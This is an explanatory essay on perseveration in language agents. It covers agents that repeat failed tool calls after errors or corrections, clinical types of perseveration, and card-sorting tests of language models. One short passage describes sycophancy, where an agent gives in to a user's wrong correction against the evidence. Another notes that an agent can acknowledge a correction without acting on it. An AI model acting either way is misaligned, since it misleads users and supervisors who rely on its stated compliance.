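# Perseveration in language agents and why in-context correction often fails to redirect them

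## What counts as perseveration in a language agent

In neurology and psychology, perseveration means continuing or repeating a response after it has stopped being appropriate, as when a patient asked to draw one loop keeps drawing loops. Language agents sometimes do something that looks similar. A language agent is a program in which a language model (a system trained to predict text) chooses actions, such as searching a folder or running a test, and other software carries them out. An agent may get an error message that explains why an action failed, then repeat exactly the same action. It may also continue with a plan after a person has typed a correction rejecting it.

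### A failed calendar call

Suppose a user asks an agent what is on the calendar for 19 September 2026. The agent sends the request `list_events(date='September 19, 2026')`. The calendar accepts dates only in the form 2026-09-19, so it returns a format error. The error message is now in the model's context, but the agent sends the same request again.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, constructed this failing call as an example of the mistakes small models make, using a simulated office with twelve tools. Models also repeated calls on their own when Gumaan let them act freely there. In one run, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model with about half a billion weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds to text), converted 88 kilometres to miles, then tried to save the answer with a file-writing call that the software rejected. It repeated the identical call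 four more times, until it ran out of steps.

A model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words, and produces new ones one at a time. The text it takes in before producing its next output is its context. In the calendar case, the context starts with general instructions, descriptions of the tools and the user's question. The instructions for the simulated office include the right date format, so it is in the context from the beginning.

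To open a calendar, the model has to produce a tool call, a piece of text in an agreed format that names a tool and supplies its arguments. The harness then runs the call. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a harness as the external execution system around a model, which covers what the model sees, which tools it may call, how results come back and when the work stops. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the harness works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the context to the model. If the model responds with a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output and queries the model again. If the model responds with an ordinary message, the user gets the message and the turn ends. A turn runs from the user's message to the agent's reply and can contain hundreds of tool calls, so an agent can repeat itself many times before the user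 says anything.

Each pass round the loop does one thing to the context:

next context = old context + action + result

Gumaan writes this as C(t+1) = C(t) ⊕ (a(t), o(t)), where C(t) is the context at step t, a(t) is the action, o(t) is its result, and ⊕ means appending the pair to the transcript, the running record of messages, actions and results that the context contains. Ordinarily, nothing is removed. In Codex, the old context is an exact prefix of the new one until the text grows too long and the harness replaces it with something shorter. Bolin explains that keeping the prefix makes the system faster, because it can reuse its computation for text it has already processed. So after the failed calendar call, the context contains everything it did before, plus the failed call, word for word, and the error.

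A correction from a person arrives in the same way. If the user types "write the date as 2026-09-19", the harness appends that message to the context too. This is in-context correction, which means feedback given as text in the context, and it does not change the model's weights. If we write the model as a function π(action | context), which gives a probability to every possible action in a given context, a correction changes the context but not π. The correction is one passage of text among all the others, including the failed call, and it can affect the model's actions only while the harness keeps it in the context.

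A product can appear to remember its users without any change to the model's weights. The news site Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* gives the example of Anthropic's Claude, whose apparent memory of a person is chat information stored in a separate database. In *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026), agents write down a lesson after each task and search these lessons later, while their weights stay fixed. Some companies do train on conversations. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes a system that turns users' interactions with a coding model into a training signal and produces a new version of the model every five hours. But that training runs outside the conversation, so a correction the user has just typed still has to work as text in the current conversation.

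### A working definition

Clinical writers have used the word "perseveration" since 1895 but have not agreed on how to classify it, as *We Move or Are We Moved?* notes. One common scheme has three types: an earlier response returns, a current one does not end, or the patient keeps a rule or approach too long. *Perseveration Found in a Human Drawing Task* defines it more briefly as "inappropriate repetition of a response". This definition is difficult to apply mostly because repetition is not a fault in itself, so one has to decide when it is inappropriate. According to *The rat's not for turning*, habitual responding is everywhere in animal behaviour, and researchers have always considered it a fast and efficient way to meet familiar demands.

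For a language agent, the word is worth using when three conditions hold:

1. *Presence*: the correction was in the context when the model produced the response.
2. *Sufficiency*: the correction, taken with the rest of the context, was enough to rule the response out.
3. *Ability*: a better response was within the model's reach.

"Response" here can mean an exact string, such as the calendar call, or a plan that the agent carries out in different words each time. The conditions describe behaviour and circumstances but do not specify a cause. A person with a brain injury and a model with a failed call in its context may repeat themselves for unrelated reasons.

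The calendar case, as described, meets the presence and sufficiency conditions. It also meets the ability condition if the model can write a date in the required form, as most models can. Gumaan's file-writing run is less clear. The model failed that task under all six versions of the harness that Gumaan tried, so it may have been unable to produce a working call. The run clearly shows repetition, but on its own it is weak evidence of perseveration.

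Ability is the hardest condition to check. Requiring the model to solve the task unaided is too strict, because what matters for perseveration is what it can do given the correction. Tablan and colleagues ran 97 customer-service tasks from a simulated bank, four times each. Mistral Large, the main model in the experiment, never solved 84 of them unaided, but it solved 22 of those 84 at least once when the agent could store and look up lessons from the verified solutions to tasks it had failed. The fairest test I can think of is to give the model the information from the correction in a context without the failed attempt and see whether it then succeeds.

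### Repeats that do not qualify

Repeating an action is most clearly right after a temporary network fault. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) sort tool errors by what the agent should do next. If a data service returns HTTP 503 (temporarily unavailable), a retry may work. If an edit fails because a required field was empty, the agent should fill in the field. If the service refuses access because a credential is missing, the agent should stop and tell the user. Some errors, such as a missing file, have no single right response.

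The retry after a 503 fails the sufficiency condition because nothing in the error message, though it was in the context, rules out the call. The retry is justified persistence, and models can make the opposite error by not retrying when they should. After temporary faults, five of the six mid-sized open models that Woo and colleagues tested repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of those five never did.

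A retry has to be safe. A timeout does not prove that a payment failed, so a second attempt might pay twice. Repeated failures also make a fault look less temporary. The fifth 503 error in a row is stronger evidence of a lasting fault than the first, but when to stop retrying is a judgement. Woo and colleagues describe a plug-in for Google's agent software that sets the limit at three retries.

Repeating an identical call can also be right because something has changed since the last one, as when a coding agent edits a program and reruns the same test. Yang, Liu and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, warn against treating every failed call as an anomaly, since a programmer may reproduce a bug on purpose or run something to test a hypothesis. They also found that an agent can stop after a single repeat. On 30 bug-fixing tasks without outside prompting, DeepSeek-V4-Pro made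 the same call twice in a row on three occasions, and each time its next call was different. They therefore had their monitoring software wait for three identical calls before intervening.

Suppose the harness deletes the failed calendar call and its error, then lets the agent try again. The model has exactly the text that led to the mistake, so if it always picks the most probable next token, it will make the same mistake. The agent will look stuck, but the repeat fails the presence condition because the context contained no correction. Gumaan distinguishes re-deriving an action in this way from copying it, where the written record of the failed call makes the model more likely to write it again. The model can also re-derive the mistake with the error message in the context, since the goal and the tool descriptions that produced it are still there. If all three conditions hold, the repeat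 counts as perseveration whether the model re-derived the call or copied it.

A lost instruction also fails on presence. Say a user tells an agent to stop editing a certain file, and an hour later the agent edits it again. If the harness summarised the conversation in between and the summary left out the instruction, the model had no correction to act on. Tablan and colleagues cite measurements by Zahn and Chana in which such summarising lost 60% of the facts and silently dropped constraints on behaviour. Checking presence requires the context that the harness actually sent, because the user's copy of the conversation may not match it. The system that Woo and colleagues built can add notes about a failure to the model's context that never appear in the user's history.

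A model that doesn't know the answer fails the ability condition. If it is told only that its answer to a hard question is wrong, it may repeat that answer because it has nothing better. More basic limits can also make a model fail this condition. In Gumaan's free-running trials with Qwen2.5-0.5B, 18% of actions were prose where the harness needed a tool call. For example, the model would say it had cancelled a meeting without calling the tool to do so. Correcting the model about dates or file names would not fix this.

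However, when an agent can stop and report that it is stuck, doing so is better than failing the same way a fifth time, and it doesn't require any knowledge the agent lacks. An observer therefore has to judge the model's ability against the responses available to it at the time. The standard for a test that forces a choice among answers is different from the standard for a job in which "I could not do this" is an acceptable result.

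Corrections can also be wrong. Suppose the agent correctly writes the date as 2026-09-19, but the user insists on "September 19, 2026", which contradicts the tool's description. An agent that points this out and keeps its format is not perseverating, because the correction fails the sufficiency condition. Giving way would be sycophancy, which means yielding to a user's view or pressure when the evidence does not support it. Corrections about what the user wants are different. In one of Bolin's examples, a user responds to a finished diagram by saying that it is missing the bike shed. The user decides whether the diagram should have one, so no fact in the context could outweigh the request.

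### What the evidence has to settle

Simple counts of repeated actions do not test for any of these conditions. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) defines repetitive action as calling the same tool with identical arguments three or more times in a row. It reports the pattern in 12.4% of one model's samples and 28.9% of another's, and interprets it as an inability to process feedback. One of its examples is an agent that typed HEAD NORTH three times. The agent may well have been stuck in a loop, but if each command moves it one step, it could also have been repeating the command to move three steps north. The count is useful as a warning sign, but it can misclassify justified persistence as perseveration.

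A search for identical strings can also miss perseveration. *Seq@K* (2026) examined how models use feedback on a failed attempt. Some revised programs were identical to the ones that had just failed. Other revisions changed things the feedback was not about. In one case, the feedback was that the model had answered an off-topic question it should have declined, and all five attempts failed on that same point. The search could miss such a run. Still other revisions made every requested change but failed because they broke something that had worked before, which is an ordinary mistake rather than perseveration.

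The relevant questions are narrower than how often agents repeat themselves. Does a recorded failure make the failed action less likely than it was before the attempt, and by how much? When a good correction does not work, is the obstacle the model's own earlier words, the form of the correction, or something about the task? Do models that fail to follow good corrections also fail to follow bad ones? Does the failure grow with the length of a conversation, after accounting for hard tasks producing longer conversations? Do laboratory tests, where researchers can establish in advance which corrections are right, agree with records of people at work, where this is usually impossible? Which changes to the message, the harness or the model get an agent to do something better rather than just different? How far can a person who supervises an agent by typing to it rely on the next correction to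 work?

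## Clinical observation: types of perseveration and their proposed causes

Clinicians disagree about the causes of perseveration as well as its classification.

### From one term to three types

Neisser introduced the term "perseveration" in 1895 for patients who gave the same response to different commands. *We Move or Are We Moved?* describes the three kinds of perseveration that Liepmann distinguished ten years later. A patient with tonic perseveration cannot end an action, and may be unable to let go of someone's hand after shaking it. A patient with clonic perseveration keeps repeating an action, such as drawing many loops instead of one. A patient with intentional perseveration repeats an earlier response when trying to respond to something new. Despite the name, the patient does not do this on purpose.

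Sandson and Albert proposed the now common three-type scheme in 1984, and suggested a different underlying fault for each type:

- *Recurrent* (an earlier response returns): a memory trace stays too active.
- *Continuous* (a current response does not end): the fault is in the control of movement.
- *Stuck-in-set* (the patient keeps a rule or approach too long): the fault is in executive function, the planning and control of behaviour.

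Recurrent perseveration corresponds to Liepmann's intentional kind, and continuous perseveration roughly covers his tonic and clonic kinds. Stuck-in-set perseveration has no clear counterpart in his scheme, because the patient repeats a way of responding rather than a particular response.

*Two Kinds of Motor Perseveration in Massive Injury of the Frontal Lobes* (Luria, 1965) describes two women with large tumours at the front of the brain whose behaviour illustrates all three types. One, a 42-year-old factory worker, had continuous perseveration. When Luria asked her to draw only one circle, she could not stop going round. But she could still switch between tasks. When he asked for a cross and a circle, she drew both, each with many extra strokes.

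The other patient, V. Fed., was 56 and could stop a movement without trouble but had difficulty changing to a new one. When Luria gave her pairs of words to repeat, she got "house, night" right, but answered "window, cat" with "window ... and night" and "snow, table" with "window ... and snow". This is recurrent perseveration, since words from earlier pairs returned in later answers. She also tapped a two-beat rhythm correctly but continued with it after Luria demonstrated three beats, which fits the stuck-in-set type.

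Some of Fed.'s behaviour fits two types of perseveration equally well. She drew a square on request, then drew squares again when Luria asked for a circle or a cross. An observer could not tell from the drawings alone whether an earlier response had returned (recurrent) or she was still carrying out the earlier task (stuck-in-set).

### Links to kinds of brain damage

The best-supported link is between recurrent perseveration and aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. According to *Perseveration Found in a Human Drawing Task*, patients with aphasia produce significantly more recurrent perseveration than healthy people or patients with damage to the right side of the brain. *Perseveration happens!* (2007) adds that patients with fluent speech often intend to say the right word but suddenly "have a perseveration happen to them".

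Perseveration can occur without frontal-lobe damage. Shindler (1984), in *Intrusions and Perseverations*, reported it in patients with Wernicke's aphasia, who speak fluently but often make little sense, and who had no frontal-lobe dysfunction. On three verbal tasks, 83% of these patients perseverated at least once, compared with 50% of patients with Broca's aphasia, in which speech is slow and effortful, and 38% of patients with anomic aphasia, in which the main difficulty is finding words. Healthy people also perseverate, in about 4% of their responses on neuropsychological tests.

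The link between continuous perseveration and the right hemisphere is weaker. *Perseveration Found in a Human Drawing Task* began with a patient, MM, who drew a person with seven fingers on one hand and six on the other after surgery on the right side of her brain. The researchers then examined 15 patients who had had similar operations, including MM, and eight drew extra fingers. They had selected only patients with right-sided tumours, so the study cannot establish how often left-sided damage has the same effect. MM could count, and she drew an octopus with eight tentacles. Because most of the patients did not perseverate on other tasks, the researchers suspected a specific problem with attention to the body.

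Stuck-in-set perseveration is frequent in Parkinson's disease, which affects the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help control movement. This is hard to reconcile with Sandson and Albert's original scheme, which linked the basal ganglia to continuous perseveration and the frontal lobes to the stuck-in-set type. The explanation may be that the two regions work together. *We Move or Are We Moved?* suggests that perseveration follows damage to the loops connecting them, which would explain why strokes elsewhere in those loops can also produce it.

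The division into three types may be too fine. In a study of 77 patients with subcortical brain damage, measures of stuck-in-set perseveration correlated with intrusive errors, while measures of recurrent perseveration formed a separate group. Patients with continuous perseveration scored higher on the stuck-in-set measures but not on the recurrent ones. Perseveration is also a poor guide to diagnosis. *Qualitative Analysis of Constructional Errors in Neurodegenerative Conditions*, a review of drawing tests, found that it occurred at low rates and did not consistently distinguish between diseases, although rates were higher in Parkinson's disease dementia than in Alzheimer's disease.

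### Proposed causes

Much of the argument about causes concerns infants rather than patients. In the A-not-B task, which Piaget described in 1954, an experimenter hides a toy in one place (A) and lets an infant find it. After one or more such A trials, the experimenter hides the toy somewhere else (B) while the infant watches. A few seconds later, many infants search at A. LibreTexts' *Development of PFC Active Memory Strength and the A not B Task* calls the error striking because the infant has just watched the hiding with great attention.

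One explanation is failed inhibition. Each time the infant finds the toy at A, the tendency to reach there gets stronger. When the toy moves to B, the infant has to remember the new place and hold back the reach to A. Diamond and colleagues argued in 1994 that infants are poor at both, so an infant who remembers B might still reach to A.

*Infant perseveration and implications for object permanence theories* presents Munakata's 1998 computer model, in which the error results from competition between two kinds of memory. An active trace is continuing activity that represents where the toy is now, and it fades unless the units that carry it keep exciting each other. A latent trace is a lasting effect of earlier experience, such as reaching to A. If the active trace is too weak after the delay, the latent trace determines where the infant reaches. According to LibreTexts, the model represents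 growing older only as stronger mutual excitation, which lets the network hold the new location for longer.

Diamond (1998), in *Understanding the A-not-B Error*, replied that Munakata's latent trace was much like the response bias in her own account. This leaves a fairly narrow disagreement. Diamond thinks the brain needs a separate ability to suppress the old response, whereas in Munakata's model a strong enough memory of the new location overrides it without one.

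Aphasia researchers also explain perseveration as competition between words. To name a picture of a cup, a patient's brain has to make the word "cup" more active than any other. If the patient has just named a spoon, "spoon" may still be partly active and come out instead. This could happen because "spoon" stayed too active, as Yamadori proposed in 1981, or because damage made "cup" less active, as Cohen and Dehaene proposed in 1998.

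There is some evidence that activation lasts too long. *Timing of implicit processes in aphasia* tested patients, most of whom had fluent aphasia, with words flashed too briefly to notice, and found that their effects lasted abnormally long. It suggests weak inhibition as the reason. If so, failed inhibition and persisting activation may describe the same fault.

The present cue also matters, as an old wrong answer seems to return most easily when it fits the new question. In *Shared processes resolve competition within and between episodic and semantic memory*, people learned word pairs such as "party–children", then a new list in which "party" went with "basket". Some gave the same wrong answer, such as "balloon", on both lists. Patients with damage to part of the left frontal lobe did this more often than healthy people when the paired words were related in meaning, but both groups rarely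 did it when the words were unrelated.

Luria attributed perseveration to pathological inertia, an abnormal tendency of brain activity to continue once it has started. In the factory worker it affected single movements, and in Fed. the whole programme of action. The term "inertia" does little more than redescribe the behaviour, but Luria also proposed that patients like Fed. cannot compare the result of an action with what they set out to do. Without that comparison, seeing a square on the paper where a triangle should be would not prompt a correction.

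The most mathematical account comes from active inference, a theory in which the brain chooses actions by inferring which course of action, or policy, it is following. Parr (2020), in *Inferring What to Do (And What Not to)*, gives the probability Q of a policy π as:

ln Q(π) = G(π) + ln P(o | π) + constant

Here G(π) is higher when the policy's expected results are informative or desirable. P(o | π) is the probability of the observations so far if the person is following that policy. Once someone starts to clap, the sight, sound and feel of clapping are evidence for the policy "clap", which makes more clapping likely. Usually G(π) outweighs this evidence when it is time to stop. Parr suggests that frontal damage impairs the ability to predict results, so a patient asked to copy three claps may continue past the third.

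As an invented example, suppose the evidence favours continuing by 2 on this logarithmic scale and the expected results favour stopping by 3. Stopping is ahead by 1, so the probability of continuing is about 27%. If damage reduces the support for stopping from 3 to 0.5, continuing is ahead by 1.5 and its probability rises to about 82%. Parr derives the momentum from the equation but does not test it on patients.

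These accounts lead to different predictions about when perseveration should get worse. The table below includes some predictions that follow from the proposed mechanisms but were not stated explicitly. "Delay" means the time between the new cue and the response.

| Proposed cause | Longer delay | More repetitions of the old response | Stronger new cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed inhibition | More errors if the person has to remember the cue | More errors, because there is a stronger habit to hold back | Limited help, because the old response still needs suppressing |
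| Weak active memory against habit | More errors, because active memory fades first | More errors | Fewer errors |
| Persisting activation | Fewer errors if the cue stays in view while the old activation fades | More errors | Fewer errors |
| Pathological inertia | Little change, apart from relief through rest | One performance can be enough, and fatigue makes it worse | Little help |
| Active inference | Fewer errors if the action has stopped, because evidence for it stops building up | More errors | Fewer errors if the person can use the cue to predict results |

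### Testing the predictions

The best data on delay and repetition come from infants. *The A-Not-B Error* (Marcovitch and Zelazo, 1999) combined results from 107 experimental conditions and found that infants were less likely to search correctly after a longer delay, as expected if they were forgetting the new location. This result counts against any account in which the old response simply fades with time.

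More A trials also made correct search less likely. An earlier analysis by Wellman, Cross and Bartsch had found no such effect, but most experiments used three A trials or fewer, which left too little variation to show an effect easily. Landers tested this more directly in 1971. When the toy first moved to B, 71% of infants searched at A after two A trials, compared with 86% after eight or ten. The groups differed more in how long the error lasted. Nine-month-olds with two A trials typically made 1.5 errors before their first correct search, and those with eight or ten made 6.5.

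With only two hiding places, every wrong search is at A, so errors could also be guesses. Diamond and colleagues therefore used seven places in a row, with A second and B fifth. If infants were guessing, their errors should have fallen evenly on both sides of B. But 36% of searches were at the two places between A and B, and 15% were at the two places beyond B. The habit of reaching to A seems to have shifted the infants' reaches partway toward it.

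Marcovitch and Zelazo explain these results with two competing systems. One depends on past reaches and gets stronger with each one, and the other represents where the toy is now. Their account doesn't include a separate inhibition process, but the results don't rule one out, because Diamond's account, which does include one, also predicts more errors after a delay and after more A trials.

The evidence on cue strength is less clear. Wellman and colleagues found that infants did better when the hiding places looked different from each other, but Marcovitch and Zelazo found no significant effect in their larger analysis.

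Fed.'s behaviour is harder for the memory accounts to explain, because even a very strong cue did not help her. Luria put an outline of a triangle in front of her, so she had nothing to remember, and guided her hand around it. She still filled the triangle with the letters she had been writing. After a thirty-minute break, she wrote letter-like shapes around its edge. Neither weak memory for the instruction nor activation that fades within seconds can explain this. Luria's explanation, inertia, fits better, though a single patient with a massive tumour is a limited basis for a general theory.

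The factory worker, by contrast, had trouble changing from one series of movements to another after several attempts in quick succession, but a short rest removed the difficulty. She drew circles with many extra strokes, yet could draw a house with hardly any. Luria, Pribram and Homskaya also write that the same subjects can perseverate in some situations and switch too readily in others. Perseveration probably has several causes, so an explanation that works for one patient may not work for another.

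### Stating a rule without following it

Some patients who repeat an error have clearly understood the instruction. When Luria told the factory worker to tap two beats, without demonstrating, she tapped a random number. Asked what rhythm she was tapping, she answered "Two beats." She could keep the rhythm when she had an example to follow, so she was able to make the movements, but the words alone did not control them. In earlier work on how words come to direct action, Luria had distinguished this function of language from that of carrying meaning.

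The factory worker did not realise that she was making mistakes, and said "I do everything correctly." Fed. sometimes noticed hers. When she wrote a row of letters instead of copying a triangle, she said "Not that", tried again and wrote more letters. At least on that occasion, she detected the error, but this did not help her to correct it. This is difficult to reconcile with Luria's proposal that such patients cannot compare what they did with what they intended.

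Milner reported a similar gap in the 1960s using the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the rule for sorting cards changes without warning. Some patients with frontal-lobe damage could state the right rule while still sorting by the old one. Zelazo and colleagues later found the same thing in three-year-olds. The children first sorted cards by colour, then an adult told them to sort by shape. Many could correctly say where the trucks should go in the shape game, but then put the next truck with the cards of the same colour.

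One interpretation is that knowing a rule and using it depend on separate systems, and another is that answering a question about the rule is easier than sorting by it. "Where do the trucks go?" mentions only the shape, whereas a card with a red truck on it also shows the colour that the child has been sorting by. A weak grasp of the new rule might be enough to answer the question but not to sort the card. Whether someone appears to know something can depend on how demanding the test is. Munakata, McClelland and colleagues (1997), in *Rethinking Infant Knowledge*, discuss a related puzzle in infants, who seem sensitive to hidden objects at three and a half months in tests of what they notice but do not retrieve them until eight months.

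A language agent can acknowledge a correction without acting on it. If it replies that it will use the right date format from now on, a supervisor can only find out whether it does by checking the next tool call.

### Clinical types and model behaviour

The three clinical types are useful for describing what agents do, but they should not be used to infer the cause, because even in people, repetition that looks alike can have different origins. *Perseveration and Other Repetitive Verbal Behaviors* (Christman, Boutsen and Buckingham, 2004) distinguishes perseveration from other repetitive speech, such as echolalia, in which someone repeats another person's words.

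Language models also differ from patients in ways that affect the predictions above. A thirty-minute wait might let a patient recover from fatigue, but it changes nothing for a model, which gets the same context afterwards. The nearest equivalent for a model is more text between the correction and the next action. Nobody could erase Fed's failed attempts, but a harness can delete a model's failed attempt from the context.

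| Clinical type | Example in a patient | Similar behaviour in a model | Where the match breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | Fed. says "night" again when the new words are "window, cat" | An agent re-sends a failed call after reading the error message | The patient usually has a new question to answer, while the agent is still on the same task. The failed call is also there in the context, word for word, for the model to copy. |
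| Continuous | The factory worker cannot stop drawing a circle | A model writes the same phrase over and over within one output | Clinicians attribute this type to the control of movement, which a model does not have. A limit on output length will also end the loop from outside. |
| Stuck-in-set | Fed. keeps to two beats after Luria demonstrates three | An agent continues with a plan that the user has rejected | The agent may not be holding on to the old plan at all. It may be working out the same plan again from the original request, which is still in its context. |

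## Card-sorting tests in patients and models

The usual clinical test for stuck-in-set perseveration is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which Grant and Berg introduced in 1948. A person sees four cards that differ in the colour, shape and number of their symbols, then matches other cards to them one at a time. The examiner says whether each match is right or wrong but never names the rule. In the standard procedure, described in *The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test and the cognitive assessment* (Nyhus and Barceló, 2009), ten correct matches in a row complete a category, and the examiner then changes the rule without warning. The test has no time limit and ends when the person has completed six categories or run out of cards.

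The test is useful for studying correction because the examiner knows the rule, so the feedback is always right. It is also easy to turn into text. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 tested language models on versions of it, and their conclusions at first seem opposite.

### Scoring a change of rule

In the invented example below, the four options are one red circle (1), two green triangles (2), three blue crosses (3) and four yellow stars (4). The rule is to sort by colour up to trial 10 and by shape from trial 11.

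| Trial | Card to match | Choice | Feedback | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Two red crosses | 1, by colour | Right | Correct, and the tenth in a row, so the rule changes |
| 11 | Three green stars | 2, by colour | Wrong | Unavoidable error, because nothing has yet ruled out colour |
| 12 | One yellow triangle | 4, by colour | Wrong | Perseverative error |
| 13 | Four blue circles | 4, by number | Wrong | Other error |
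| 14 | Two yellow crosses | 3, by shape | Right | Correct |
| 15–18 | Four more cards | By shape | Right | Correct, making five in a row |
| 19 | One green star | 1, by number | Wrong | Failure to maintain set |

The error on trial 13 is sensible. Once colour is ruled out, the person has to try either number or shape, and will pick the wrong one about half the time. On trial 19, the person had found the rule and then lost it. Clinicians usually count a failure to maintain set when an error follows at least five correct matches but comes before the tenth. Trial 11 is open to dispute, since some scoring formulas count it as perseverative simply because the choice follows the previous rule.

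Each card shown in the table matches a different option on each attribute, but many other cards match the same option on more than one. For example, a card with two green stars matches option 2 on both colour and number, so if someone picks option 2 on trial 12, an observer cannot tell whether they are still sorting by colour or have started to try number.

Ambiguous cards also change what the person can learn. Three green triangles match option 2 on both colour and shape. If that card came up on trial 11, someone still sorting by colour would hear "right" and have no reason to suspect a change. But a wrong answer to an ambiguous card may rule out two rules at once. In a deck with every combination of four colours, four shapes and four numbers, 40 of the 64 cards match the same option on at least two attributes.

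### What a low score means in patients

Milner found in 1963 that patients who had lost tissue from the upper outer part of the frontal lobes completed fewer categories and made more perseverative errors than patients with damage elsewhere. As *Shared cognitive mechanisms of hypnotizability with executive functioning and information salience* notes, most patients can learn the first rule, but those with prefrontal damage often struggle to adopt a new rule and hold back the old one. Stuck-in-set perseveration would produce this pattern of good performance before the rule changes and old-rule errors after it.

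In 2002, Barceló and Knight found that patients with prefrontal damage also made many random errors, which neither followed the old rule nor helped to find the new one. A patient who keeps losing the new rule can complete as few categories as one who never gives up the old rule, so a low number of completed categories does not show perseveration. Nyhus and Barceló conclude that the traditional test also fails to distinguish frontal from non-frontal lesions.

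### Models that answer at once

The most pessimistic results for models come from *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* by de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025). They gave a text version of the card-sorting test to six open models, a small and a large one from each of the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families. Each model sorted 102 cards in one conversation and had to answer with only an option number. They repeated the test with 30 prompts, combining three versions of the instructions with ten layouts, so that the results would not depend on one wording. The rule changed after 10 to 15 cards, whether or not the model had learned it.

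The models got between 27% and 44% of the cards right. The researchers estimated human accuracy at about 77%, based on an earlier experiment in which people averaged 58.9 errors in 252 trials. Perseverative errors made up 31% to 50% of the models' answers. Qwen2-7B had the highest rate, at 50%, and only 6% of its answers were other errors.

It is doubtful that this result shows severe perseveration, because the models' accuracy did not rise and their perseverative errors did not fall as they saw more cards under the same rule. A model can perseverate on a rule only if it was following that rule earlier, so a later match by colour is not perseveration if the model never picked up the colour rule.

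The models' choices were not random. On an unambiguous card, one wrong option follows the previous rule and two do not, so random choice would produce about twice as many other errors as perseverative ones. Five of the six models made more perseverative errors than other ones. I think the safest conclusion is that these models used feedback poorly, and that it is unclear how much of the problem was keeping to a rule they had learned.

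The instructions may have contributed. Only one of the three printed versions warns that the rule may change, although all three tell the model to try something different after an error. The original version also contains a faulty example, which gives number as the rule but marks "four green triangles" as the correct match for two yellow triangles, a match by shape. If the models received the example as printed, it would have misled them about one of the three rules.

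### The effect of reasoning before answering

Models can do far better when they reason before each answer. Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025), in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, tested three models that accept both images and text. Each session had 64 cards, and the rule changed after ten correct matches in a row. The models received the cards as either images or text, and either answered directly or wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers ran each combination ten times. The table gives the average number of categories completed. Thirty healthy adults averaged 4.7.

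| Model | Text, with reasoning | Images, with reasoning | Text, direct answer | Images, direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.8 | 2.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o | 4.6 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The models' training data may have included descriptions of this famous test, so Hao and colleagues also built a version about alien planets, with orbits, atmospheres and moons in place of shapes, colours and numbers. The models again did well on text with reasoning and badly without reasoning, which makes it unlikely that they had simply memorised the test.

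Hao and colleagues counted every wrong match that followed the previous rule as a perseverative error, including the unavoidable one after each rule change. With text and reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 6.3 such errors per session, and people made 6.9. The rule changes once for each completed category, so about five of these errors were unavoidable for both Claude and people. That leaves roughly one avoidable error per session for Claude and two for people.

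When the models answered directly, perseveration was much more severe than the averages suggest. A model that never completes the first category has no previous rule, so it cannot make a perseverative error on this count. With text and direct answers, GPT-4o averaged 11.6 perseverative errors over ten runs, but it completed a category in only three of them. Those three runs must account for all 116 errors, or about 39 each. They took 12 cards on average to complete the first category, so GPT-4o wrongly followed the rule it had learned on about three quarters of the remaining 52 cards. The same calculation for Claude gives about 32 errors in the 48 remaining cards, in each of five runs.

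These runs are better evidence of stuck-in-set perseveration than the results from de Langis and colleagues, because in them a model learned a rule and then kept it even when accurate feedback contradicted it. The same models could do the task when they reasoned first.

Reasoning may make such a difference because the model can write down, for example, that it matched by colour and that colour was wrong, then use that sentence in later trials. With direct answers, the transcript contains little more than the cards, option numbers and "right" or "wrong". To use an error, the model has to work out which attribute its last choice matched, discard that attribute, and apply another one to the new card, all before it produces a single number. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the last request in a text session averaged 9,885 tokens with reasoning and 6,631 without, which suggests that the earlier reasoning stayed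 in the context. Hao and colleagues did not test this explanation by deleting the reasoning between trials.

Hao and colleagues also asked the models to role-play patients with particular impairments. When Claude acted as someone with poor inhibitory control, it completed 1.5 categories instead of 5.0. They suggest that models may have a brain-like architecture for changing rules. I don't find this persuasive, since a model that follows an instruction to act impaired may only be imitating descriptions of patients. They also warn that the simulations may reflect stereotypes.

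### Measuring persistence and loss separately

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested ten models from 2025, all with reasoning switched on for the card-sorting task. A model completed a rule by making five correct matches in a row. The easy version had three possible rules and a limit of 64 guesses, while the hard version added background colour as a fourth rule and allowed 96.

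They used separate measures for keeping a bad rule and losing a good one:

- *Perseverative response rate*: of the choices made after feedback had ruled out at least one rule, the share that followed a rule already ruled out. The count starts again whenever the correct rule changes.
- *Failure-to-maintain-set rate*: of the choices made after three correct matches in a row, and before the next change, the share that were wrong.

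In the invented example, feedback rules out colour on trial 11, so Haznitrama and colleagues' perseverative response rate covers the eight choices on trials 12 to 19. Two of these follow a rule already ruled out (colour on trial 12 and number on trial 19), so the rate is 2/8, or 25%. Hao and colleagues' formula also gives two perseverative errors, but on trials 11 and 12. Haznitrama and colleagues' rate is closer to what perseveration means, because it leaves out the unavoidable error on trial 11 and requires earlier feedback against the rule. It is also broader, because it counts a return to any rejected rule, not just the previous one.

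On the hard text version, seven of the ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, had perseverative response rates below 1% and never lost a rule after three correct matches. The other three had rates of 21% (GLM-4.6V), 51% (Qwen3-VL-235B) and 68% (GLM-4.5V).

GLM-4.5V is an unusually clear case of perseveration. It completed three rules on average and never made an error after three correct matches, yet about two thirds of its relevant choices followed a rule that feedback had already rejected. OpenAI's o4-mini had nearly the opposite problem on the easy image version. It returned to rejected rules in only 9% of cases, but made errors 32% of the time after it seemed to have found the right rule. Their overall scores were similar, at 0.31 and 0.35 out of 1, so the overall score does not distinguish these two kinds of failure, a problem Barceló and Knight identified in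 patients.

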